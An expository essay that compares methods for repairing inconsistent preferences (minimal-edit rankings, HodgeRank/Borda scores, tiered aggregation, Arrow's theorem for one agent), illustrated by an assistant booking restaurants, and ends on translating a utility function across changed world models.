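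The assistant can avoid the dependence on timing by keeping the original arrows and repairing them afresh whenever the options change. A then returns to first place when C and D close. But B still overtakes A when C and D open, even though the diner's only stated preference between the two is for A.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the arrows represent. Suppose she has a true ranking, each of the 24 possible rankings is equally likely beforehand, and each comparison she reports has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. That error rate is within the range that Keswani and colleagues found for repeated questions about kidney patients. The probability of a ranking that contradicts m of her comparisons is then proportional to (1/9)^m, so the most probable rankings are those that require the fewest changes. From A → B alone, the assistant should be 90 per cent confident that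 A is better. With all five arrows, it should be 78 per cent confident that B is better, because her preferences for B over C and D, and for C and D over A, are also evidence, even after C and D close. On these assumptions, the assistant should repair the ranking first and remove the closed restaurants afterwards.

But if her reports are accurate, she prefers A to B, and the assistant should not tell her otherwise when she is choosing between those two. It could ask her again. If she again says she prefers A, and this answer is independent of the first, the probability that A is better rises from 22 to 72 per cent.

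Another option is to weight her preferences by strength and choose the ranking that reverses the least total strength. If the other four arrows each have a strength of 1, keeping A above B means reversing at least two of them, so A → B survives if its strength is greater than 2. This protection is limited, because if ten restaurants each formed a cycle with A and B, A → B would need a strength greater than 10 to survive.

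The assistant could instead protect some arrows from edits. Mindolin and Chomicki, in *Minimal Contraction of Preference Relations*, give algorithms for discarding preferences while keeping those the user chooses to protect. If we protect A → B in EGEDmin, the cheapest repair takes five edits instead of three, and there are six answers instead of two, since C and D can each go either above A or below B. All six keep A above B, and the closures don't change that. However, the assistant overrules two of the diner's comparisons rather than one.

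### Which parts of a repaired ranking are stable

Some closures cause no trouble. If a ranking repairs the agent's preferences by changing as few comparisons as possible, then any unbroken stretch of it does the same for the options in that stretch. Suppose B, C, D, A is such a ranking, and take the stretch C, D, A. If another order of those three options changed fewer comparisons, we could use that order in the full ranking. B would still be above all three, so its comparisons with them would stay the same, and the full ranking would change fewer comparisons than before. That is impossible, because B, C, D, A already changes as few as possible.

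So the diner can keep her repaired ranking when options disappear from the top or bottom. If B closes, the ranking C, D, A still changes as few of the remaining comparisons as possible. The closures of C and D caused trouble because those options were between B and A, and the comparisons with them were the reason for ranking B above A.

Voting theorists know this property from Kemeny's rule, which takes each voter's ranking of the candidates and picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters as little as possible. Each pair of candidates that a voter ranks in the opposite order counts as one disagreement. The economist Peyton Young called the property local independence of irrelevant alternatives. The same proof works for Kemeny's rule and EGEDmin because both add up a separate penalty for each pair, and it also works if the arrows have different strengths.

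The property also speeds up the search for a smallest repair, meaning one that changes the fewest comparisons. Removing the last option from a smallest repair leaves a smallest repair of the remaining options, so a program can solve small sets first and use the results to solve larger ones. Twenty options have about a million subsets, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. A million subsets is manageable, but the number doubles with every added option, so this method also soon becomes impractical.

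A stronger guarantee holds if the diner's preferences divide the options into two groups, with everything in one strictly preferred to everything in the other. niplav calls this complete domination and proves that EGEDmin preserves it. Suppose she prefers each of our four restaurants to each of three burger bars. If some ranking puts a burger bar above a restaurant, we can move all the restaurants to the top while keeping the order within each group. This affects only comparisons between the groups, all of which now match her preferences, so the new ranking requires fewer changes to those preferences. Every ranking that requires the fewest changes must therefore have all the restaurants on top.

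So EGEDmin can repair each group separately. Adding a fourth burger bar does not change the order of the restaurants as long as she prefers every restaurant to it, however she compares it with the other three bars. Adding an option can change the order of two others only if she prefers it to some existing options but not all, or if some comparison is missing or tied.

### Keeping what was already consistent

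A person's preferences may be inconsistent overall but consistent within some groups of options. In niplav's example, an agent has consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. A good repair would leave the order within each of those two groups unchanged.

A set of options is a consistent subset if the agent's arrows already rank it without ties and adding any other option would break this. niplav's criterion requires each consistent subset to keep its order in at least one of a method's answers. EGEDmin fails this criterion in our example, where each of the five pairs the diner has compared is a consistent subset. Both answers preserve the order of four pairs, but neither preserves A → B.

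To see how common such failures are, niplav calculated the share of answers that preserve each consistent subset, then averaged it over the subsets and then over all patterns of arrows. The average was 0.995 for three options, 0.984 for four and 0.969 for five. Without the patterns in which an option has an arrow to itself, the average for three options is 0.990. It is below 1 only because of the two patterns that form a cycle, where each preference survives in two of the three answers. EGEDmin thus preserves most of what was consistent when there are few options, but niplav conjectures that the average falls towards zero as the number of options grows.

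Any method that meets the criterion must sometimes return a huge number of answers. niplav proves this using a stack of k groups of three restaurants. The diner's preferences form a cycle within each group, and she prefers every restaurant in a higher group to every restaurant in a lower one.

- A consistent subset contains exactly two restaurants from each group. All three would bring in a cycle, and if there were fewer than two, another could join. There are three possible pairs in each group, so there are 3ᵏ consistent subsets.
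- Any ranking reverses at least one arrow in each cycle. It therefore preserves at most two of the three pairs in each group, and at most 2ᵏ of the consistent subsets.
- A method that preserves every subset somewhere must return at least 3ᵏ/2ᵏ = 1.5ᵏ rankings.

With 30 restaurants in ten groups, there are 59,049 consistent subsets, and one ranking preserves at most 1,024 of them, so preserving them all takes at least 58 rankings. With 60 restaurants, the minimum is 3,326. EGEDmin preserves every consistent subset in this example, but it needs 59,049 answers for 30 restaurants.

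Since the number of answers grows exponentially, so does the time it takes to write them all out. In this case we could save time by listing the three possible orders for each group and saying that any combination will do. niplav suspects that there are other patterns with no such shortcut but hasn't found an example. The result matters less for an agent who needs a single ranking, because even with just one cycle of three, any ranking she adopts will reverse at least one of the cycle's arrows.

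### Repairing and revising

niplav says that a literature review found no academic work on the specific question of how to resolve inconsistent preferences. This is true only if we take the question very narrowly. Patrick Slater's paper of 1961, from which Slater's problem gets its name, was about inconsistencies in a set of paired comparisons. Mindolin and Chomicki had also studied how to discard as few preferences as possible while keeping the rest free of cycles.

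The closest match is *Efficient minimal preference change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan, 2018), which is about how an agent can accept a new preference while giving up as few old ones as possible. In its example, Alice prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas, together with everything that follows from these by transitivity. She then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples, and comes to prefer bananas to apples. She has to drop her old preference for apples over bananas and also break every chain of other preferences that implies it. This means dropping at least three preferences, the old one itself and one for each of the two fruits ranked between apples and bananas. She could drop all the preferences that put bananas below another fruit, and adding the new preference would then give the ranking bananas, apples, pears, oranges. Or she could drop all those that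 put apples above another fruit, which would give pears, oranges, bananas, apples.

EGEDmin would instead return Alice to her original ranking, because it treats new and old arrows alike and reversing the new one breaks her cycles with the fewest changes. This ignores what she heard about the benefits of bananas, which is clearly wrong if she has really changed her mind. EGEDmin makes more sense when the agent has no reason to trust one arrow more than another, for example when an assistant has collected them all from the same set of bookings.

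Revision is also easier to compute. Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that removes one preference in time proportional to the number of options. Removing a set of preferences while losing as few others as possible is NP-hard, but there is a fast algorithm for sets whose members can be removed one by one in any order with the same result. An agent that deals with each conflict as it arises therefore has an easy computation each time, but the order of the conflicts can affect its final preferences.

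Alechina and colleagues don't require the agent to compare every pair, whereas EGEDmin does. The method in Haret and Wallner's *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* is closer to EGEDmin because it returns complete rankings. When a diner who ranks A, B, C comes to prefer C to A, the method returns the two rankings that reverse the fewest pairs: C, A, B and B, C, A. Haret and Wallner show that no single statement of her preferences can express this result, because the two rankings agree only that C is above A, which also allows C, B, A. The method takes a statement as input, so it is hard to apply again to this result when her preferences next change. They prove that a broad class of methods based on distances between rankings has the same problem. To solve it, they assume that the agent would rather give up some comparisons than others, which settles the choice between C, A, B and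 B, C, A.

niplav allows missing comparisons and any number of cycles, and doesn't distinguish old preferences from new ones. None of this work makes quite the same assumptions, but the basic idea of restoring consistency with as little change as possible was already well established.

### Leaving disputed pairs unranked

Methods that return complete rankings must order every pair of options. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) instead proposes combining several users' preferences into tiers and ordering only options in different tiers. A parameter τ, between 0 and one half, limits the share of users whose preferences may be overruled in any comparison between tiers.

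The method draws an arrow from x to y if more than a share τ of the users hold x to be at least as good as y. Two options go in the same tier if the arrows lead from each to the other, and the arrows between tiers determine the order of the tiers. In an example with four options, all five users prefer both of the first two options to both of the others. With τ at 0, this gives two tiers of two options. With τ at 2/5, the method can overrule two of the five users and rank all four options. The computing time is proportional to the number of pairwise preferences, whereas finding a ranking that changes the fewest comparisons is NP-hard.

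Kadekodi and colleagues also prove that when someone adds an item, two existing items in different tiers either keep their order or end up in the same tier, and two items in the same tier stay together. This is a weaker version of the restriction condition, since it allows the method to withdraw a comparison but not to reverse it.

We can apply the method to our diner by treating her as a group of one and setting τ to 0. When only A and B are open, A is in the tier above B. When C and D open, the cycles connect all four restaurants and put them in a single tier. If the assistant has kept her original arrows, A moves above B again when C and D close. If it has kept only the tiers, repairing early has lost her preference between A and B, which is still a smaller error than reversing it, as EGEDmin did.

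For a single person, though, the method can discard many preferences. Kadekodi and colleagues recommend treating a missing comparison as indifference, so that later answers can't overturn the result. If our diner hasn't compared a new restaurant with any of the others, all the restaurants go into one tier. This is safe, because her answers might complete a cycle, but it makes the method useless until she has tried the new restaurant. Tiers also can't represent the preferences of Sartre's student. Staying at home would have to share a tier with both versions of joining the Free French, which would erase his preference for the better terms.

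An assistant that has to book a table must eventually choose a restaurant. In our example, it should probably ask about A and B again, since A → B is the only arrow in both cycles. If the diner says she prefers B, the cycles disappear, leaving B at the top, C and D in the middle, and A at the bottom. If she insists that she prefers A, the assistant has good reason to doubt one of the other four comparisons, or to accept that her preferences really are circular.

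## Repairing a ranking by fitting a score to each option

A method that counts reversed comparisons treats the diner's weak preferences the same as her strong ones. Weighting the arrows by strength corrects this, but finding the best ranking is still slow. HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues proposed in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), is much faster. It scores the options so that the differences between scores match the preference strengths as closely as possible, then ranks the options by score.

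### From strengths to scores

Suppose the diner judges the Afghan (A), Bangladeshi (B) and Chinese (C) restaurants by five criteria, which rank them as follows:

- Food and service: A, B, C
- Price and distance: B, C, A
- Noise: C, A, B

The strength w(A,B) is the number of criteria that favour A over B minus the number that favour B over A. Three criteria favour A and two favour B, so w(A,B) = 1 and w(B,A) = −1. Similarly, w(B,C) = 3 and w(C,A) = 1. Her overall preferences form a cycle, although each criterion ranks the restaurants consistently.

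HodgeRank looks for scores s that make the following sum as small as possible, taken over every pair of options x and y that she has compared:

sum of (s(x) − s(y) − w(x,y))².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Only differences between scores matter, so we can require the scores to add up to zero. If she has compared every pair and all the comparisons count equally, the solution is

s(x) = (sum of w(x,y) over every other option y) / n,

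where n is the number of options. To see why, note that at the minimum, the differences s(x) − s(y), added up over all y, must equal the strengths w(x,y) added up over all y. Since the scores sum to zero, the differences add up to n × s(x). In the example,

s(A) = (1 − 1)/3 = 0, s(B) = (−1 + 3)/3 = 2/3, s(C) = (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3.

The repaired ranking is B, A, C.

The Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781, gives the same ranking. With n options, each voter gives n − 1 points to her first choice, n − 2 to her second, and so on down to 0. If we treat the five criteria as voters, B gets 6 points, A gets 5 and C gets 4. An option with b points from m voters has won b comparisons and lost m(n − 1) − b, so its HodgeRank score is (2b − m(n − 1))/n. This rescales and shifts the Borda points without changing the order.

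Unlike the Borda count, HodgeRank also works when some comparisons are missing. The short formula no longer applies, but the scores still come from a set of linear equations. The diner discussed earlier had the preferences A → B, B → C, C → A, B → D and D → A, and had never compared C with D. If each arrow has a strength of 1, B scores 1/4, C and D score 0, and A scores −1/4. EGEDmin gave two rankings, one with C above D and one with D above C, whereas HodgeRank gives a single ranking in which C and D are tied. A restaurant that she has not compared with any other would also get 0 under the usual convention, which puts it in the middle of the list even though nothing she has said supports that position.

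### What the scores leave out

The fitted scores put A below B by 2/3, but the diner preferred A by 1, so the fit is off by 5/3. It is off by the same amount for the other two pairs. The strengths of her preferences around the cycle add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, but differences between scores always add up to 0 around a loop, since the loop ends at the score where it began. Least squares therefore subtracts an equal share of the 5, which is 5/3, from each strength. If the strengths were the dollars she would pay for each swap, a money pump could take $5 from her in each round.

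Jiang and colleagues regard this remainder as part of the result because it shows how far to trust the ranking. They divide the sum of the remainder's squares by the sum of the squared strengths. Here the ratio is 3 × (5/3)² / (1 + 9 + 1), or about 0.76, so most of what the diner reported is a cycle. They say that in such a case there is no reason to consider the scores more informative than the cycle.

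They also separate the remainder into two parts. The local part consists of cycles that break down into triangles of compared options, as in the example. The global part, which they call harmonic, consists of cycles around gaps in the data. Suppose the diner has compared four restaurants only in a ring, A → B → C → D → A, each with a strength of 1. The ring is inconsistent, but it contains no triangles because no three of the restaurants have all been compared with one another. HodgeRank gives all four a score of 0. If she then compares A with C, the ring splits into two triangles and the inconsistency becomes local. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) summarises the result as a sum of three parts, one consistent, one globally inconsistent and one locally inconsistent.

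According to Jiang and colleagues, a large local part with a small global part means that the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. People might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This inference can fail because a triangle can connect the top option with the bottom one. When every pair has been compared, the global part is zero whatever the preferences are, so a zero global part is not evidence that the ranking of distant options is reliable.

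A more useful check tests one pair at a time. For each triangle that contains the pair, it divides a third of the total around the triangle by the pair's difference in score. If the result is above 1 in absolute value, the cycle affects that comparison more than the scores do. For A and B it is (5/3)/(2/3) = 2.5. Jiang and colleagues applied this check to Netflix customers' ratings of six films over 74 months. Average ratings drifted during that time, so the researchers compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. Only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*, had values above 1, which were 3.6 and 4.1 in two triangles. The order of these two films also depended on how the researchers measured strength.

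The remainder was smallest, at 0.30 of the total, when they counted only which film each customer preferred. It was 0.77 for differences in ratings. They report 1.15 for ratios of ratings, which must be a mistake or use a different measure. Giving every film a score of 0 would leave a remainder of exactly 1, and the best scores can't leave a larger one.

### Preferences as directions

HodgeRank assumes a list of separate options. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes an approach by Aird and Shovelain (2020) that starts instead from a continuous space of states, such as all combinations of wealth and security. An arrow at each point shows which way the agent would like to move and how strongly. The preferences are consistent if the arrows all point uphill on some landscape, whose height is then the agent's utility.

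Suppose one more unit of security is always worth 2 to someone, while one more unit of wealth is worth 1 when her security is low and 3 when it is high. Starting with little of either, she gains security (+2), gains wealth (+3), gives up the security (−2) and gives up the wealth (−1). She is back where she started, but by her own valuations she has gained 2. This could not happen if each combination of security and wealth had a fixed score. Her preferences would be consistent if security were worth 4 once she was wealthy, because the total would then be 2 + 3 − 4 − 1 = 0.

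Helmholtz decomposition, the continuous counterpart of HodgeRank, splits the arrows into a part that follows a landscape and a part that circulates. The result still depends on the set of options. If the arrows circulate, the best-fitting landscape depends on which region of states is used to fit it, much as HodgeRank's scores depend on which restaurants are open.

### Removing the lowest option

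If C closes, the scores of A and B become 1/2 and −1/2, so A ranks first. When C was open, B ranked first and C last, so removing the lowest-ranked restaurant reverses the order of the other two.

The reason is easiest to see from the formula for the gap between two scores, when every pair has been compared:

s(A) − s(B) = [2w(A,B) + sum of (w(A,x) − w(B,x)) over every other option x] / n.

The direct comparison counts twice, and each other option adds one indirect comparison. When C is available, the direct comparison contributes 2 in favour of A. The indirect comparison through C contributes −1 − 3 = −4, because B does better against C than A does. The total is −2, and dividing it by the number of options, three, gives a gap of −2/3.

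HodgeRank thus fails the restriction condition. It also fails order independence, since the assistant ranks B first for the diner if it fits the scores before C closes and then deletes C, but ranks A first if it waits until C has closed to fit them. EGEDmin fails both conditions too, but removing options from the top or bottom of its ranking doesn't change the order of the rest, whereas with HodgeRank it can. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda count isn't consistent when alternatives are eliminated and that Kemeny's rule is, although Kemeny's rule also guarantees this only when the eliminated alternatives are at the top or bottom of the ranking.

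The two methods can't disagree completely. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem, published by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin in 2000, that the Borda count always ranks the first option under Kemeny's rule above the last, and Kemeny's rule always ranks the first option under the Borda count above the last. Beyond that, the two orders can differ in any way. In our example, HodgeRank's ranking B, A, C reverses two of the diner's preferences, each with a strength of 1, while A, B, C would have reversed only one of them.

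HodgeRank does this because it subtracts 5/3 from every comparison in the cycle, which is more than the strength of two of them. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) presents a more cautious method, which treats votes that form a cycle as a collective tie, removes as much of these cycles as possible, and derives a partial order from the remaining votes. In the example, each comparison loses 1, the strength of the weakest. Only a preference for B over C remains, with a strength of 2, and A is not ranked against either. When C closes, the diner's preference for A over B returns. The method withholds that preference instead of reversing it, but the diner can't use the ranking to choose between A and B while C is open.

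### Copies of an option

Now suppose her strengths are w(A,B) = 1, w(A,C) = 1 and w(B,C) = 2. There is no cycle, and her arrows give the ranking A, B, C. But suppose the booking service lists C several times under different names. With k copies of C, the gap between A and B is

[2w(A,B) + k(w(A,C) − w(B,C))] / (k + 2) = (2 − k)/(k + 2).

| Copies of C | s(A) − s(B) | Order of A and B |
|---|---|---|
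| 1 | 1/3 | A first |
| 2 | 0 | Tied |
| 3 | −1/5 | B first |

As the number of copies grows, the gap approaches w(A,C) − w(B,C) = −1, and the influence of the diner's direct comparison of A with B shrinks to zero. If diners tend to prefer B to some poor restaurant by a wide margin, the owner of B could exploit this by listing that restaurant three times. The softmax rule has a similar flaw, because it counts an identical second bus as a new alternative.

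The overall measure of inconsistency gives little warning, because with three copies the remainder is only 15 per cent of the total and the fit looks good. The check on single pairs gives a clearer warning, with a value of 3.3 for A and B. The assistant could also look for pairs that the scores order against her stated preference and ask her about those.

The weights that Procaccia and colleagues proposed for near-copies in training data solve this problem. If the copies of C share a total weight of 1, the gap between A and B stays at 1/3 however many copies there are. The weights don't help with the earlier reversal, where C was a genuinely different restaurant.

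### When strengths add up

There is one case in which adding or removing options can never reverse the others. Suppose that for any three options the strengths add up:

w(A,C) = w(A,B) + w(B,C).

For any other option x, we then have w(A,x) − w(B,x) = w(A,B). The sum in the formula for the gap has n − 2 terms, and each equals w(A,B), so

s(A) − s(B) = [2w(A,B) + (n − 2)w(A,B)] / n = w(A,B).

The gap between the scores of A and B no longer depends on the other options. It equals the strength of the direct comparison between A and B in every option set that contains both, so their order can't change. Adding copies of an option doesn't change it either.

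Jiang and colleagues give exchange rates as an example. If the strength of one currency against another is the logarithm of the rate between them, strengths add up exactly when nobody can profit by trading through three currencies and back to the first. Their data on seven currencies satisfied this condition up to rounding error. For a person whose strengths are the amounts she would pay or accept for a swap, the same condition rules out money pumps, including some that a ranking allows. The diner with strengths 1, 1 and 2 has no cycle in her arrows, but a dealer can still make 2 dollars per round by paying her 1 dollar to take C instead of A, then charging her 2 dollars to swap C for B and 1 dollar to swap B for A.

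Whether real strengths add up depends on what they measure. If they are the log odds of someone picking one option over another, they add up exactly when the choices satisfy Luce's axiom for pairs, which people and language models often violate. If the assistant records only which restaurant she prefers, with a strength of 1 each time, the strengths can't add up for any three restaurants she strictly ranks, because each strength around the triangle is 1 or −1, and three such numbers never sum to zero.

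This last case is less serious than it sounds, because if her arrows form a ranking without ties, each place down the ranking lowers the score by 2/n. HodgeRank therefore returns the same ranking, and keeps the remaining options in that order when others close. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reaches the same conclusion, but by mistakenly arguing that scores can fit such a ranking perfectly. When all the strengths are 1, three ranked options get scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which are in the right order even though the differences between them aren't all 1.

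### Rescaling objectives to the available options

A similar fault occurs in a common way of combining objectives measured in different units. For each objective, the designer gives the worst available option 0 and the best one 1, places the others in proportion, and adds up the results. Suppose the diner cares about how many dollars of her budget are left after dinner and about the quality of the food in points. In that order, the restaurants offer

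A (10, 0), B (5, 6), C (0, 10).

Both objectives range from 0 to 10, so A gets 1 + 0 = 1.0, B gets 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and C gets 0 + 1 = 1.0. B comes first. A Danish restaurant then opens at (−30, 0), with food as bad as A's at a price 30 dollars over her budget. Nobody would choose it, but the first objective now ranges from −30 to 10:

| Restaurant | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
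| B | 1.1 | 0.875 + 0.6 = 1.475 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 |
| D | – | 0 + 0 = 0 |

C has overtaken B because the range of the first objective is now four times as wide, so a dollar counts for a quarter as much as before. B's advantage of 5 dollars over C has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.125, while C's advantage of 4 quality points still counts for 0.4. Stretching a scale like this is also one suggested explanation for the decoy effect in people.

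The solution is to set the scales once, on a fixed reference set, and keep them when options are added or removed. If 10 dollars and 10 quality points each always count for 1, D gets −3 (a negative total does no harm), and B still beats C, 1.1 to 1.0.

Fixing the scales makes the order stable, but not necessarily correct. If the reference set had included D, C would always have been ahead. B should beat C when 5 dollars are worth more to the diner than 4 quality points, that is, when a dollar is worth more than 0.8 points. We can't learn this from the range of prices in a city, so it would be better to ask her and choose the scales accordingly.

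### Arrow's theorem for a single agent

Could a cleverer method combine the criteria without such reversals? If it uses only the order in which each criterion ranks the options, the answer is essentially no. The reason is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved about combining the preferences of several people. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), it says that with at least three options and at least two people, no procedure satisfies all of these conditions:

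- Unrestricted domain: the procedure can handle any combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two options in the result depends only on how each person ranks those two.

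In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker, in a chapter called *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. The agent's different criteria, or sides of her character, take the place of the people in a society. A dictator is then a criterion that always prevails, as price would for someone who picks the cheaper restaurant and considers the food only when prices are equal. This is less objectionable within one person than a dictatorship over a society, and a strict dietary rule may well work this way. But most diners will sometimes pay more for better food. List, in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, combines the two versions by having several people each rank the options on several dimensions. He shows that the impossibility then creates a risk of both dictatorship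 by one person and dominance by one dimension.

Arrow's framework keeps the set of options fixed, while the restriction condition is about sets that change. But for a method that computes its ranking afresh from how each criterion ranks the open options, the restriction condition implies Arrow's independence. Suppose such a method always puts restaurants A and B in the same order, whichever other restaurants are open. That order must be the one it gives when only A and B are open, which depends only on how each criterion ranks those two. So any such method that satisfies the restriction condition must break one of Arrow's other conditions.

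Many people would rather give up independence. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it an unfortunate idea and blames logical positivism for leading Arrow to impose it. One argument against independence is that other options carry information about how strong a preference is. If one criterion ranks eight restaurants between A and B while another ranks A and B side by side, the difference between A and B is probably bigger on the first criterion, and the Borda count uses this information. But the eight restaurants might be eight listings of the same place, in which case their number reflects how the booking service lists restaurants more than how strongly the diner prefers one to the other.

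### What strengths add to rankings

The other solution is to use the strength of preferences as well as their order. Arrow excluded strength because he thought there was no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. This objection is weaker when all the preferences belong to one person, since the diner can often say how much money she would give up for better food. If she can value every criterion in dollars, the assistant can add up the values for each restaurant. The total for A doesn't depend on B or C, so the method satisfies the restriction condition, and no single criterion has to dominate.

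The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of a cycle that strengths can resolve. In George Schumm's story, someone is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison the other two colours seem equally attractive. Suppose that each ball in fact has an attractiveness of 0, 1 or 2, and that she notices only differences of 2:

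| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The boxes are equally good, and the cycle comes from the differences she overlooked. HodgeRank would also give them equal scores if her three preferences were equally strong.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if we can measure an option's strength on each criterion but can't compare strengths across criteria. Rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1 is an attempt to make those strengths comparable, but the scale depends on which options are available, which is why D could reverse the order of B and C.

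HodgeRank can reverse the order of A and B when C is added or removed. Jiang and colleagues argue that impossibility theorems don't undermine the method, because their data include preference strengths and have many gaps, and because they look for cycles as well as a ranking. These points are true but don't prevent reversals. When the data are complete and record only the direction of each preference, HodgeRank is the Borda count, to which Arrow's theorem applies. If the data include strengths, and A's lead over B plus B's lead over C doesn't equal A's lead over C, adding C can change whether A or B ranks higher.

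A fixed reference set can stabilise HodgeRank too. The assistant could score each restaurant by its average strength against a permanent list of reference restaurants, whether or not they are open. If the list is A, B and C, the scores stay at 0, 2/3 and −2/3 after C closes, and B remains ahead of A. This satisfies the restriction condition without contradicting Arrow's theorem, because the order of A and B still depends on how the criteria rank C. However, when only A and B are open, the assistant sends the diner to B, although she has said she prefers A. As with early repair under EGEDmin, this makes sense if her comparisons with C are evidence about how good A and B are, but not if her direct comparison is accurate.

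### HodgeRank and minimal editing compared

HodgeRank's clearest advantage is speed. If every pair has been compared, the assistant only has to add up each option's strengths. If some comparisons are missing, the time grows at most with the cube of the number of options, whereas minimal editing is NP-hard. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* reports that a variant of the method ranked 17,770 films from about 100 million Netflix ratings. But separating the remainder into its local and global parts takes time that grows, in the worst case, with the ninth power of the number of options.

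HodgeRank also gives a single answer if we accept ties. For a cycle of three equally strong preferences, it scores every option 0, so its answer expresses none of the preferences. EGEDmin returns three rankings for the same cycle, each of which keeps two of the three preferences. If the diner wants a ranking without ties, all six orders fit HodgeRank's scores equally well.

When comparing how well HodgeRank and EGEDmin preserve consistent subsets, niplav counts a preference as preserved even if HodgeRank turns it into a tie. In a cycle of three restaurants, HodgeRank therefore scores 1, although its result no longer shows which restaurant the diner prefers, while EGEDmin scores two thirds. Over all patterns of arrows, HodgeRank averaged 1 for three options, 0.978 for four and 0.932 for five. In random samples with ten options, it averaged 0.701. EGEDmin did slightly worse with three options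 and slightly better with four and five. A stricter count would lower HodgeRank's averages.

If an agent strictly prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, EGEDmin keeps that group on top. niplav conjectures that HodgeRank does the same when every arrow has a strength of 1, and confirmed it for all patterns with up to five options and random samples with up to 13. There is a short proof for the case where the agent has compared every pair. Suppose the options are p restaurants and q burger bars, and the agent prefers every restaurant to every burger bar. A restaurant wins q comparisons with burger bars and loses at most p − 1 to other restaurants, so its score is at least (q − p + 1)/n. A burger bar loses p comparisons with restaurants and wins at most q − 1 against other burger bars, so its score is at most (q − p − 1)/n. Every restaurant therefore scores at least 2/n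 higher than every burger bar.

The guarantee no longer holds when preference strengths vary. If w(A,B) = 1, w(A,C) = 1 and w(B,C) = 4, the diner prefers A to both of the others, but the scores are 2/3 for A, 1 for B and −5/3 for C. HodgeRank ranks B first because she prefers it so strongly to C, even though C is not what she would choose instead of B. An assistant that needs only her first choice should check for an option she prefers to all the others before it fits any scores.

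Unlike EGEDmin's rankings, scores can serve as utilities for gambles. With scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3, dinner at A is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C. This assumes that her strengths measure differences in utility, and it doesn't repair inconsistent preferences about gambles. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair replaces an 89 per cent chance of $1 million in both options of the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of nothing, so the two preferences together violate the independence axiom. If the assistant enters the four gambles as options, the preferences form two separate arrows and no cycle, so HodgeRank doesn't change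 them.

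## Translating a utility function into a new model of the world

Fixed scores can keep a ranking stable when restaurants open or close, but not when the assistant's model of the city no longer contains restaurants. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an example from physics. An agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The movement of atoms determines the temperature, and therefore the agent's utility. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, and then the agent can no longer tell which states are good.

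### Identification, shift and crisis

An agent's ontology is the set of states or objects in terms of which it models the world and states its goals. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* separates three terms that are easily confused:

- Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things that a goal mentions inside a given world model. For the temperature agent, this means working out which parts of its classical model represent atoms.
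- An ontological shift occurs when someone has already solved that problem, and the world model then changes while the goal keeps its old terms. The temperature agent undergoes one when it adopts quantum physics.
- An ontological crisis is the result of a shift. The agent's goal may no longer determine what it should do.

An agent may keep running through a crisis. If a program looks up the utility of a state missing from its table, it might crash, but it might also return zero or the utility of whichever old state had the same number.

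Ontology identification can be hard even if the model never changes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two difficulties for designers who want an agent to make diamonds. They may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since carbon atoms contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something else. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is and still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model. Anyone trying to interpret a trained neural network will face the second difficulty even without new discoveries in physics.

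### Fitting a map between two models

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to another state, and the agent receives an observation. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of the observation. The agent's possible actions and observations stay the same when it changes models.

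Let φ(x, y) be the probability that the new state y corresponds to the old state x. The new state's utility is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U₁(y) = sum of φ(x, y) × U₀(x) over every old state x.

If we treat the agent as unsure which old state it is in, the utility of a new state is an ordinary expected utility. It always lies between the lowest and highest old utilities, so the agent can never discover a state that it values more than any state in its old model.

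The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states, and that it come close to a one-to-one matching when the models are nearly the same. To achieve this, he also fits a map ψ from old states to new ones. (He calls it φ⁻¹, though it needn't be a true inverse.) The two maps should let each model predict what happens in the other. For example, to predict an action in the new model:

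1. Use φ to translate the current new state into probabilities over old states.
2. Use the old model to predict what the action does.
3. Use ψ to translate the prediction back into new states.

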